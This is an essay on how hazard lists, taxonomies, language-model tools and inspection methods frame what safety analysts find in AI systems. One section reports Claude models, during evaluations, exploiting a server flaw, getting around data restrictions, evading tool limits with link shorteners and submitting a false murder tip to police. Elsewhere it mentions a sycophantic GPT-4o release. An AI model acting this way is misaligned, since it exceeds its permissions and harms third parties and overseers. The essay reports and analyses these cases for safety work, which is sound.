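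The list of four risks affects the overall grade less visibly. Anthropic's models, for example, score 85.7, 73.3, 75.4 and 59.8 on the four risks and 73.5 overall, which is the plain average. Each risk therefore counts for a quarter of the overall score, however likely or severe it is. If the Code had kept large-scale discrimination as a fifth systemic risk, the same models could have received different overall scores.

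Such a dashboard can show which models do better on the four risks and how much their answers depend on wording. It cannot reveal hazards outside those risks, and it covers each risk only as far as the chosen benchmarks do. Flattering one lonely user probably falls outside the Code's definition of harmful manipulation, so a model that does this could get a good grade unless one of the 19 benchmarks tests for flattery. Emmerson and colleagues warn that some harms may be weakly represented or absent.

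Readers may not take this in. When 21 volunteers tried the dashboard, 20 felt they understood what the scores represented, but only 10 felt they understood what the scores did not represent. The sample was small and the volunteers rated their own understanding, so the true figures could be quite different. Still, people in the car experiment had similar trouble with what was missing from the tree.

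Other outside evaluators look at different things. According to Emmerson and colleagues, FAR.AI's leaderboard focuses on how well models' safeguards withstand attacks, while the Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices and governance. A company could therefore do well on one and badly on another. None of the three is designed as a general survey of effects on society, such as lost jobs or a decline in people's skills.

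### Actions that the tests did not score

A model can also cause problems while it is being evaluated. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these actions into four groups: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data, and using link-shortening services to avoid a tool's limits. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

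The evaluations had other purposes. Some tested whether a model could attack a practice system, and others graded it on tasks that required the live internet. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, the records of what the model did, from July 2026 onwards. The reviewers began with cybersecurity tests in which the model was not supposed to have internet access, then added tests in which it could have reached the internet. They first looked for incidents as severe as some Anthropic had already reported, found none, and then searched for milder ones.

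In the best-documented case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a false one. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The tip had gone to spam and no investigator acted on it, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

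Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms in general. A false murder tip could reasonably count as destructive, so the model may have failed to apply an item already on its list, a difficulty HAZOP teams also have with the guideword "other than".

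The account suggests that a test score for completing a task may not reveal what else a model did along the way. In most of these cases, people found out only because they went back to the transcripts with a different question. The account does not show how common such actions are, since Anthropic, as Rijo notes, gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed. It also does not show that a better checklist would have found the false tip sooner, because monitoring every run promptly might have been enough.

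Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It says its new tools blocked every case it described. This is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, so the result is weaker evidence that the tools would block kinds of action nobody has seen yet.

### The case for fixed checklists

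OpenAI weighed its testers' unease against users' approval and decided to release the April update, a judgement that turned out to be wrong. No checklist forced that decision, and a fixed rule that an unresolved objection from a tester delays the launch would have made the release harder. These failures are therefore not a clear case for fewer lists and more judgement.

Comparing models over time also requires keeping some tests the same. If a company uses new questions for each model, a better score may mean only that the questions were easier. Georgetown Law asked how the April update and previous models had performed on OpenAI's safety measures, and what result the company required for release. Nobody can answer these questions unless the company used the same measures for the update and the earlier models and set the required result beforehand.

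The brief also asked who was accountable for authorising the release. This is much easier to establish when a checklist records who approved each item and on what evidence. The checklist also protects the staff who run the tests. A tester who has to argue for an extra week of work before every launch will sometimes lose, particularly when a competitor is about to release something. If the work is already on the list, a manager who wants to skip it has to justify doing so.

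A published list also lets outsiders see when something is removed from it. On 15 April 2025, shortly before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which governs its tests for severe risks. The new version dropped "mass manipulation" from the risks OpenAI would assess before release. Georgetown Law could point this out because earlier versions were public. There is no evidence that the removal led to the sycophancy problem, which is a different kind of harm, but a change like this deserves public debate.

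The strongest practical objection is that developers can train their models on fixed tests, deliberately or by accident. Prandi and colleagues mention that OpenAI used data from two mathematics benchmarks to train GPT-4. A high score may then reflect memory more than ability. The dashboard's method partly addresses this by changing the wording of questions while keeping the subject and the scoring rule. But rewording also makes results somewhat less comparable, because it can change what a question tests. When a human rater compared a sample of the altered questions with the originals, only 83 per cent still tested the same harm, and the share was lowest for questions on manipulation.

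Developers can also add tests to a fixed checklist. OpenAI could add a test for sycophancy and keep its tests for cyberattacks, and the older results would remain comparable. But every addition takes time and money, so someone will eventually want to remove a test that no model has failed for years. Removing it may be sensible, as long as the company announces the decision and gives its reasons.

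## Language models as hazard analysts

Language models can now produce a list of hazards within seconds from a description of a system. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, mentions vendors and consultancies that claim such help cuts the work of certifying a product's safety by 60 to 80 per cent.

The prompt guides the model much as guidewords guide a HAZOP team. For the refund assistant, the prompt might describe how the assistant handles a request, tell the model to answer as an angry customer, include the 24 MIT subdomains or three example hazards, and ask for a table with ten rows. Each of these choices could change the answer. A bare request avoids most of these choices, but Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* argues that a prompt such as "list hazards" does not suit safety engineering, partly because the answers often lack a consistent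 structure. Engineers therefore add structure to the prompt, which also frames the model's analysis.

### A sentence that ruled out other hazards

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, tested an early version of ChatGPT on a water heater. They called their method co-hazard analysis, because a person questions the model and treats its answers as ideas to check. They asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of the heater, using STPA phrases such as "too early" and "stopped too soon". A typical question was whether turning on the heating element too early could push the water above 90 degrees.

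The two researchers then rated every word of the answers. Of the 78 answers, 64 per cent contained something correct and useful. The share of incorrect words rose from 11 per cent for the simplest heater to 36 per cent for the most complex. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the wording of the prompt still matters. The description of the heater ended with the sentence "There are no more dangerous events". In trial runs without that sentence, ChatGPT's answers included other dangers, such as the water freezing. Diemert and Weber did not count how often this happened, but the difference suggests that a single line in a prompt can exclude a class of hazards.

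They also noticed that reviewing ChatGPT's reasons made them think harder and often gave them ideas that were not in the answer, a benefit that a score for correct words does not measure.

### Three tools for software teams

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for people who develop or audit AI. The tool uses a language model to list the people a system might affect, then pairs each of these stakeholders with a type of error, such as a hiring system rejecting a qualified applicant. It turns each pair into a short story that ends "you may be harmed because", and crowd workers or the model complete it. In a test with GPT-3 and 98 crowd workers, this produced 4,113 answers for five kinds of system, and only 7 per cent of them were meaningless or not harms.

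In all five cases, the completions from GPT-3 and the crowd together covered more kinds of harm per stakeholder than those from either alone. For a system that monitors employees' messages, the averages were 14.1 for GPT-3, 13.7 for the crowd and 19.2 for both. But each source completed every story three times, so the combined figure comes from six attempts. It would be fairer to compare it with six attempts by GPT-3 alone.

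Farsight is a tool that works inside the software people use to write prompts for new AI applications. It compares a prompt with more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database and shows the most similar ones. A language model then suggests the application's uses, stakeholders and harms. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested Farsight with 42 Google employees, who first listed the harms of an email summariser without help, then used one of three aids on a different application, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser without help.

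After using Farsight, one group listed an average of 2.4 more harms than before. A second group used a simpler version and listed 3.0 more. A third used a document that combined a Microsoft guide with Shelby and colleagues' harm taxonomy, and listed slightly fewer than before. Only the full version of Farsight sorts harms by that taxonomy, so the taxonomy probably did not cause the gain. Suggestions about the application itself seem to have helped more.

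Seven raters judged the additional harms to be no more likely or severe on average than the others. This is weak evidence about quality, though, because the raters agreed little more than chance would predict, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used their collection of model cards to write risk reports automatically. Their tool looks up the cards and recorded incidents most similar to a new model, and GPT-4o rewrites the risks found there. The tool sorts these risks with Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy and matches them to example uses from ExploreGen. According to *RiskLens* (2026), ExploreGen also classifies uses by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. A single report can therefore combine several existing frames.

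The tests differed in whether they could give credit for a hazard outside the material supplied.

| Test | Material supplied | Measure of success | Credit for a hazard outside it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | STPA phrases and one named danger per question | Correct and useful words | For new causes, but not for new dangers |
| AHA! | Stakeholders, types of error, a few example harms | Meaningful harms, which researchers categorised afterwards | Yes |
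| Farsight | Incident reports, three kinds of use, five types of harm | Number of harms, with ratings | Yes, but without a separate count |
| RiskRAG | 2,672 model cards, 649 incidents, a taxonomy | Match with risks already on popular cards | No, apart from a manual check of ten models |

RiskRAG's main test used the model cards of 215 popular models. The tool recovered 60 to 78 per cent of the risks that developers had listed, depending on its settings, but only 13 to 34 per cent of the risks it proposed were on the card. The rest could have been false alarms or real risks that the developer had left out, and both count as errors in the score. When Rao and colleagues checked ten models by hand, they found that most of the additional risks were relevant. For one Google model, these included malicious use, which developers seldom mention.

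RiskRAG also gives priority to risks that have already caused an incident and to those that apply to more of its example uses. This is sensible for a busy developer, but it disadvantages hazards that have never happened. Slow harms would also tend to rank near the bottom, because incident databases rarely record them. In a user study, 74 per cent of 50 developers preferred a RiskRAG report to an ordinary model card, but their preference does not show which risks the report missed.

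Every story in the test of AHA! began with a wrong prediction, so nothing directly prompted the tool to look for harm from a system that works as intended. It could have missed the shop's voucher policy for the same reason a HAZOP could.

### HAZOP and STPA with fewer people

Researchers have also asked language models to apply the established engineering methods. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, 2023) used ChatGPT for an STPA of an automatic emergency brake and of a system that manages electricity demand, and concluded that it might be too unreliable to do this without human help. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (*Large language models powered system safety assessment*, 2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini each do an STPA on their own. They found weaknesses in both analyses, though ChatGPT's was generally more comprehensive.

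*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested four leading models on HAZOP. According to Siddique, 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios the models produced were valid. This is not much better than the 10 to 30 per cent for the HAZID program from around 2000, although the two tests probably defined a good scenario differently.

Newer models still have trouble with some of this work. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. The models often described plausible hazards but left out details of the situation that were critical to the danger. Unexpected braking, for example, is much more dangerous on a wet motorway than in a car park. The models were worse at rating risk, where the best score was 0.261 out of 1. Another language model graded the hazard descriptions against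 reference answers, so a real hazard that the industry's analysts had missed might have earned little credit.

### Different models with similar gaps

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) provides some evidence on whether a company can fill one model's gaps by asking another. Allaham and Diakopoulos took 514 descriptions of AI technologies from news articles and asked GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model from another company, for one negative impact of each. The prompts contained no categories. The researchers then sorted the models' answers, and the impacts that the articles had reported, into ten categories. The table shows six of these categories.

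| Category | News articles | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 16.9% |
| Economic impacts | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety of autonomous systems | 1.2% | 0% | 0.8% |

Both models wrote far more about jobs and the economy than the journalists did, and almost nothing about governance, which here includes a lack of accountability and decisions that nobody can explain. Using both models instead of one would therefore hardly have helped with governance. But Allaham and Diakopoulos prompted the models for only one impact, which encourages the most obvious answer, and requesting ten might have filled some of the gaps. They also trained two models on impacts from the news, and these wrote about governance roughly as often as the journalists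 did, which is unsurprising because they had learned from the same kind of articles.

Two models can have similar shares of answers in each harm category and still describe different hazards. For example, a quarter of each model's answers could concern economic harm, but the people losing their jobs could be quite different. To measure how similar the models' ideas are, researchers would have to compare individual hazards, including those from repeated runs of one model.

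Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, found a clearer case of a shared gap. Five models almost always noticed when one sensor exceeded its safety limit. None gave a precautionary warning when several sensors were high but still below their limits. This resembles HAZOP's difficulty with several deviations at once. Iqbal also presented the readings as tables and as ordinary sentences. Neither format was consistently better, but ChatGPT-4o did significantly better with sentences, so a prompt's format can matter even when the facts are the same. The models were fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

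### Analysts who take over the model's frame

In Wang and colleagues' study, most people began with how the feature could fail, much as they would in an FMEA. After using Farsight, more of them began with who would use the feature and for what. Several said they had adopted Farsight's order of uses, stakeholders and harms, or its division of uses into intended, high-stakes and misuse. People who had used the document with the taxonomy called it a "mental checklist". Participants evidently learned a way of approaching the task as well as some examples, and kept using it for at least a few minutes after the aid was removed.

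This was probably an improvement for software engineers, many of whom had never considered harms before. It would be less welcome if they also stopped looking for technical faults, and a reader could not tell that from a higher total number of harms.

Siddique calls the general problem a "competence shadow", in which an AI's draft narrows what an analyst considers. The theory describes four effects: the draft shapes what analysts count as a relevant hazard, checking it leaves less time for searching, analysts doubt hazards they think of that the draft omits, and managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes. Siddique multiplies these effects, so if each one left an analyst with 80 per cent of their ability to find hazards, all four together would leave about 41 per cent (0.8⁴).

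The size of the effect is uncertain. Siddique estimates that analysts spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort on checking, but this figure does not come from measurements of hazard analysis. Multiplying the effects assumes that they don't overlap, but they can, because an analyst with no time to search will have few findings to doubt. The closest evidence Siddique cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. Whether hazard analysis is such a task depends on the model and the system.

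### Changing only the words of the prompt

AHA! came close to testing the effect of vocabulary alone. In some of its stories, it replaced "you may be harmed because" with a more specific phrase, such as "you may experience financial strain because". The mix of harms changed significantly in all five scenarios. For hiring and loans, the financial wording produced more examples of lost money and opportunities. A subtler change, from an error about one "post" to errors about "posts", had no measurable effect on the mix.

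The first result is partly trivial, since anyone completing a sentence about financial strain will write about money. Buçinca and colleagues also pooled the answers of GPT-3 and the crowd, so the result does not show how strongly the prompt affected GPT-3 alone. It does not show anchoring either, because testing for that would require a prompt that suggests a figure and then asks the model for its own estimate.

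A better experiment on vocabulary would use one system, such as the refund assistant, and four prompts:

- The first contains no list.
- The second contains a taxonomy, such as the 24 MIT subdomains.
- The third contains the seven HAZOP guidewords.
- The fourth asks the model to answer as a customer, a thief, a member of staff and a manager.

The description of the assistant, the requested format and the number of hazards would stay the same across prompts. Running each prompt 30 times on each of three models, with 20 hazards per run, would produce 360 lists and 7,200 hazards. Reviewers who did not know which prompt had produced a hazard would merge duplicates and judge which hazards were valid. Building some faults into a working copy of the assistant beforehand would make part of the scoring independent of the reviewers' opinions.

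The experimenters would count the distinct valid hazards from each prompt and measure the overlap between any two lists as the number of hazards in both divided by the number in either. If two runs produce 20 valid hazards each and share 12, the overlap is 12/28, or 43 per cent. High overlap between runs of the same prompt and low overlap between different prompts would show that the vocabulary influences which hazards the model finds. If overlap were equally high in both cases, changing the vocabulary would make little difference.

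Counting hazards "outside the list" is harder, because the guideword "other than" arguably covers everything and the first prompt has no list. One solution is to remove a random half of the taxonomy's headings in some runs. If the model then finds fewer hazards under the missing headings than it does with no list, the partial list has suppressed them, much as giving people some items from a list hinders their recall of the rest (part-list cuing). If it finds just as many, companies can worry less about gaps in the taxonomies they paste into prompts.

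### A wider search or a familiar one

The best argument for using language models is that they can be more thorough than people. Guiochet's analysts left most of the deviations from their sequence diagrams uninterpreted, and people get tired in long sessions. A model can work through thousands of deviations, then start again with different guidewords.

But people still have to review the results. If 19 to 37 per cent of scenarios are valid, as in the HAZOP test, someone reviewing a list of 1,000 has to reject between 630 and 810, and reviewers get tired too. The professionals whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed thought that AHA! might turn the problem of generating ideas into a demanding problem of reviewing them. A second model could do some of the sorting, but it might wrongly reject the unusual hazards that made the longer search worthwhile.

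Language models may mostly repeat the published taxonomies in their training data. RiskRAG reuses published risks by design. Repetition could also explain the similar gaps in GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, but both models could instead favour jobs and privacy because people write about those subjects so often. AHA!, Farsight and RiskRAG used models far weaker than today's, so their results provide little evidence about whether a current model can find a hazard that nobody has published.

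Repeating well-known risks can also be useful. Rao and colleagues found a section on risks in only 14 per cent of model cards, so many developers would benefit from a tool that reliably reminded them of these risks. So would the shop's manager, who has probably never read a risk taxonomy. A team that has already worked through the MIT repository needs hazards that are not in it, and there is much less evidence that models help find those.

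## Combining and rotating frames

Since every list leaves something out, a team could give its members different lists and pool what they find, or change the list from one review to the next. Software engineers have tested the first idea in many experiments. In perspective-based reading, one person reads a document as a future user of the software, another as its designer and another as its tester. Experimenters compare what these readers find with what other people find when they share one checklist or read in their usual way. The experimenters usually know which defects a document contains, so they can calculate the share each reader found.

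### Experiments with assigned perspectives

Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tested the method on professional developers at NASA. Developers reading as testers wrote tests for each requirement, those reading as designers drew up a rough design, and those reading as users wrote a manual. They also answered set questions, such as whether two requirements would lead to similar tests with contradictory results. Everyone reviewed two documents with their usual method on one day, then learned one perspective two days later and applied it to two other documents. The developers worked alone, and the researchers simulated teams of three by pooling individual results.

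*Using Inspection Technology in Object-oriented Development Projects* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and El Emam, 2000) compared how well 18 practitioners found defects in software design diagrams using perspective-based reading and checklist-based reading. *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading* (Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues) made the same comparison with 59 students at Osaka University.

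| Readers and documents | Measure | Share of defects found with perspectives | Share found otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 NASA developers, bank machine and car park | Teams of three | 62.4% | 48.2% (usual method) |
| 13 NASA developers, flight software | Teams of three | 85.3% | 79.3% (usual method) |
| 18 practitioners, design diagrams | Teams of three | 58% | 43% (checklist) |
| 59 Osaka students, design diagrams | Individuals | 69% | 70% (checklist) |

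The NASA figures come from the main run in 1995. In a pilot with 12 other developers, teams gained about 9 points on the bank machine and car park and 1 point on the flight software. Neither gain was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

Practice may explain part of the improvement at NASA, because everyone used the usual method first and no control group repeated it. The order of the documents may explain more, because the developers read the bank machine or car park document second on the first day and first on the day they used perspectives. According to *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading: Data analysis*, a later blog post on The Shape of Code that reanalyses the original data, people detected more defects in whichever document they read first that day, and perspectives made no noticeable difference. But the reanalysis covers only individuals, and for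 the flight software the reading order put perspectives at a disadvantage, so the six-point gain for teams is harder to dismiss.

Teams can also improve without any division of labour. On the bank machine and car park documents, individual NASA readers found 24.6 per cent of the defects with their usual method and 32.1 per cent with a perspective. Three readers who found defects independently at these rates would together find roughly 57 and 69 per cent respectively, a gain of about 12 points. The simulated teams gained 14 points, so most of their gain could come from each person reading better, perhaps because writing tests or a manual requires close attention, and only a little from the perspectives leading people to different defects.

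The near-tie at Osaka is misleading because checklist readers examined all the diagrams, while perspective readers saw only those assigned to their perspective. Perspective readers spent an average of 51 minutes, at 10.2 minutes per defect, or about five defects each. Checklist readers spent 63 minutes, at 6.2 minutes per defect, or about ten defects each. The experimenters had planted 15 defects, so the perspective readers' 69 per cent must refer to a smaller set of about seven. Simulated teams of three also did better with the checklist in every comparison where the difference was statistically significant.

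Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, tested whether perspectives lead people to different defects. Thirty students read the bank machine or car park document from one of the three perspectives. The defects they found did not differ significantly between perspectives. Readers found 24 defects in each document, 10 of them under all three perspectives.

The published data can also be used to compare mixed teams, with one reader per perspective, and uniform teams, with three readers who shared a perspective. In the car park document, both kinds of team would have found 14.3 defects on average. In the bank machine document, mixed teams would have averaged 14.9 and uniform teams 14.4. Uniform teams using the most successful perspective for each document would have found more than the average mixed team, with 15.2 defects in the car park document and 16.6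 in the bank machine document, though no perspective was significantly better than the others.

The test could still have missed a modest difference between perspectives. Regnell and colleagues checked its sensitivity by simulating ten readers per perspective, but only five per perspective had read each real document. Even with ten, the chance of finding a defect had to differ by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points for the test to detect it, and the average student found only 25 per cent of the defects. Perspectives did seem to lead readers to different defects at the engineering company Robert Bosch, where 11 professional developers read program code from three perspectives and their findings overlapped little.

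### Why the results conflict

How well perspectives perform depends heavily on what they are compared with. *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) combined the available experiments and found no clear benefit overall. On requirements documents, teams with perspectives did better than teams that read without guidance, but worse than teams with checklists. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias, so the results may depend partly on who ran the experiment. Laitenberger, for example, worked on both the NASA experiment and the one with 18 practitioners.

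Results also depend on the document being read. *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004) describes two Brazilian replications with students. Perspectives did better than a checklist on one document, but in the first replication the checklist did better on the other. Regnell and colleagues list eight earlier experiments that compared scripted reading (from perspectives, or for particular classes of defect) with a checklist or unguided reading. Scripted reading did better in five, there was no significant difference in two, and the result depended on the document in one.

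Readers may also ignore their assigned perspectives and all read in the same way. In one of the NASA flight documents, all three perspectives found 8 of the 15 defects, compared with 5 of the 23 that readers found in the bank machine document. Some of this difference would arise anyway, because readers who each find half of the defects will overlap more than readers who each find a quarter. But several developers were tempted to go back to their old method on the familiar flight documents, and one admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do."

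Counting all defects equally can hide a reading method's benefit. Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin (2003), in *An experimental comparison of usage-based and checklist-based reading*, found that people who read with the user's priorities in mind were better than checklist readers at detecting the faults most critical to users. For the shop, one hazard that costs thousands of customers money may matter more than five small ones.

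Mixing whole methods may help more than mixing perspectives within one method. *Investigating the defect detection effectiveness and cost benefit of nominal inspection teams* (Biffl and Halling, 2003) used experimental data to model teams whose members do not communicate. Teams that combined different reading techniques were considerably more effective than teams that used only the best single technique. This fits Regnell and colleagues' result if a designer and a tester with similar instructions differ less than two people with different techniques. HAZOP guidewords and a taxonomy of harms also differ greatly, since only the taxonomy has a place for a voucher policy that works as intended. But Biffl and Halling's teams were modelled, and nobody in these experiments looked for AI hazards.

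Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*, give four reasons why checklists might do badly. Checklists are often based on past defects, so readers miss new kinds. They contain too many questions and seldom explain how to answer them. They do not require readers to document their analysis. They also make all readers check everything, which can overwhelm them with detail. Assigning each reader a perspective addresses the last three problems, but someone has to choose the perspectives. A team of users, designers and testers has nobody to represent people who never use the software but are harmed by it.

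### Estimating what nobody has found

When two teams search separately, the overlap between their lists gives some indication of how many hazards both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists mark the fish they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one team finds 12 hazards in the refund assistant and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, so it seems to find about 60 per cent of hazards. If its 12 hazards are 60 per cent of the total, the total is 20:

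estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 hazards between them, so about four of the estimated 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 remain to be found. If they had 8 in common instead, they would have found only 14 hazards, but the estimate would fall to 12 × 10 / 8 = 15 and they would think only one was missing.

A shared taxonomy can have this effect. Suppose the assistant has 20 hazards, and a taxonomy has headings for ten of them. Two teams use it, and each has a 90 per cent chance of finding a hazard with a heading and a 20 per cent chance of finding one without. On average, each team finds 11 hazards, and 8.5 of them are on both lists. The overlap is high because both teams used the same headings, so the estimate is only 11 × 11 / 8.5, or about 14. Together the teams have found 13.5 hazards on average, so they will think they have found nearly everything when they have missed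 six or seven.

Different taxonomies can cause the opposite error. If the second team's taxonomy has headings for the other ten hazards, each team still finds 11, but only 3.6 are on both lists. Together they find 18.4 of the 20 hazards, which is much better, but the estimated total rises to about 34. A team that gives people different vocabularies should therefore not use the resulting lists for the estimate.

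Data from Regnell and colleagues show how large the error can be in practice. If the five readers of a document who shared a perspective count as one team, comparing the three teams in pairs gives three estimates for each document. All six estimates are between 23 and 27 defects, but the documents contained 29 and 30. Three are below 24, the number of defects that readers had already found in each document. No reader found the remaining five defects in one document and six in the other, and hard defects like these do not show up in the overlap between teams.

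Other studies also found errors in this direction. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates are then substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute the error to assumptions that software development does not fully meet, and propose a correction based on experience. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, report that most evaluations recommend a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, and say that the field needs more experience using the method in practice.

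The estimate is also imprecise. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer a range to a single number. For lists of 12 and 10 with 6 in common, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent range from the 16 known hazards to about 25. The estimate also depends on judgements such as whether "account theft" and "stolen password" are the same hazard, and one more match would lower it from 20 to 17. A high estimate is still a useful warning that the search should continue, but a low one is weak evidence that it can stop, especially when everybody has read the same taxonomy.

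### A procedure for the refund assistant

The shop could combine these ideas in six steps. Suppose four people take part: the manager, a member of the service staff, the developer who set up the assistant, and an outside fraud specialist. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on AI hazards. In the labels below, "tested" means experimenters have studied the step itself on another task, "inferred" means results about something similar support it, and "untested" means only reasoning supports it.

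1. List hazards individually, without prompts (working alone is tested, leaving out prompts is inferred). Everyone gets the same full description of the assistant, which avoids the problem at Osaka, and writes for half an hour. In three of the experiments that Regnell and colleagues summarise, meetings produced no net gain in defects, because the losses offset the gains. Prompts come later because early examples can make other items harder to recall.

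2. Give each person a different vocabulary (tested, with conflicting results). The developer gets the HAZOP guidewords, including "early" and "late". The staff member gets STPA's four types of unsafe action, the manager gets a taxonomy of harms, and the fraud specialist goes through the process as a thief and then as an honest customer. Each also produces something, as the NASA readers did. The developer might write tests, and the manager might write the complaint that an angry customer would send. Experience in a role had little connection with results at NASA, so the shop need not match vocabularies to jobs.

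3. Record which prompt produced each hazard (untested). The record should also show who listed the hazard before seeing any prompt. Recording this will not find a hazard by itself, but the next three steps depend on it.

4. Examine the "other" category (inferred). Any hazard that fits none of the vocabularies goes here, and the team looks for what the entries have in common. If one concerns gifts, another a parent's bank card and a third a joint account, the form probably needs a heading for refunds where the customer is not the person who paid. Simply estimating how likely "other" hazards are would not do this, and people tend to put that figure too low anyway.

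5. Estimate what is still unseen (tested on software, where estimates are usually too low). The team uses only the lists from the first step. It pools the manager's list with the staff member's and the developer's with the fraud specialist's, then compares the two. If these contain 12 and 10 valid hazards with 6 in common, the estimate is 20. If the vocabularies then bring the total to 23, the unprompted lists shared some blind spots.

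6. Keep a fixed core and rotate the rest at each review (untested). The core might consist of the HAZOP guidewords and a set of tests that every version of the assistant has to pass. At the next review, people exchange the other vocabularies, and the team replaces one of them with something new. If a rotated prompt uncovers a serious hazard, a test for it joins the core.

After the second step, part of the shop's record might look like this:

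| Hazard | Listed without a prompt by | Prompt that also produced it |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with a stolen password gets a refund | Manager, developer, fraud specialist | Role of a thief |
| The assistant pays before the goods come back | Staff member | "Early" |
| Customers accept vouchers when the shop owes them cash | Nobody | "Financial loss" |
| Staff lift a pause while fraud continues | Nobody | "Stops too soon" |
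| Someone who received a gift cannot return it | Staff member | None, filed under "other" |

Over several reviews, the record would show which vocabularies keep producing valid hazards that nobody had listed unaided, and which mostly repeat what people already know. If the shop missed a hazard that later led to an incident, the manager could also use the record to check whether no prompt covered it or somebody had the right prompt and still overlooked it, since those problems need different remedies.

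There is especially little evidence for rotation. In the NASA experiment, nobody read the same document twice, because people would have remembered the defects they had found. The closest evidence comes from the Danish distillation plant, where a second method found most of what HAZOP had missed, but by then the team also had the operating instructions. A team that reviews an unchanged assistant with a new vocabulary might gain less.

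### Cost, false alarms, comparability and responsibility

Using four vocabularies need not take longer than using one. If four people each spend half an hour alone, an hour with a vocabulary and two and a half hours merging the lists, the total is 16 working hours. Primatech estimates two hours for a simple node, so an ordinary HAZOP of the assistant's two nodes would also take four people 16 working hours. Larger teams are harder to justify. In Biffl and Halling's model, the effort needed to find each additional defect rises steeply as a team approaches complete coverage, and above a certain team size, choosing the right mix of techniques matters more than adding another inspector. An organization that can spare only two people could still give them different vocabularies.

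Experimental results on efficiency conflict as sharply as those on coverage. Laitenberger and colleagues' teams took 56 minutes per defect with perspectives and 132 with a checklist, while the Osaka students were slower per defect with perspectives, partly because they had fewer defects to find. Guidance does not always help, because people have to understand it as well as the code, according to a summary of *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, an experiment on modern code review. It helps mainly with long and complex code, and short lists work better than demanding ones. This is a reason to give each person one short vocabulary instead of giving everybody all four.

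False alarms are a more serious objection, because pooling lists can increase their share. Suppose each of the four people writes down 8 valid hazards and 4 that could not happen. The valid ones overlap, so the pooled list might contain 16 of them. If the false alarms are all different, the list also contains 16 of those, and their share has risen from a third to a half. False alarms also distort the estimate. If two of the first team's 12 hazards are impossible and neither was on the other list, removing them lowers the estimate from 20 to about 17.

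The team therefore has to check the hazards before it counts them. For each entry, someone who did not write it can try to produce the hazard in a test copy of the assistant. This works for a refund to the wrong person but not for a slow decline in staff skill, so some entries will remain a matter of judgement. The team should not discard hazards just because only one person listed them. When two teams find 12 and 10 hazards with 6 in common, 10 of the 16 known hazards are on only one list, and finding those is the reason for having two teams.

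Changing the vocabularies also makes results harder to compare, just as changing test questions does. The shop should therefore base any claim about improvement on the fixed core alone and report findings from the rotated part separately. This limits how much it can rotate. A large developer that has to compare a dozen models will probably want most of its tests in the core, but the shop has only one assistant, so it can rotate more.

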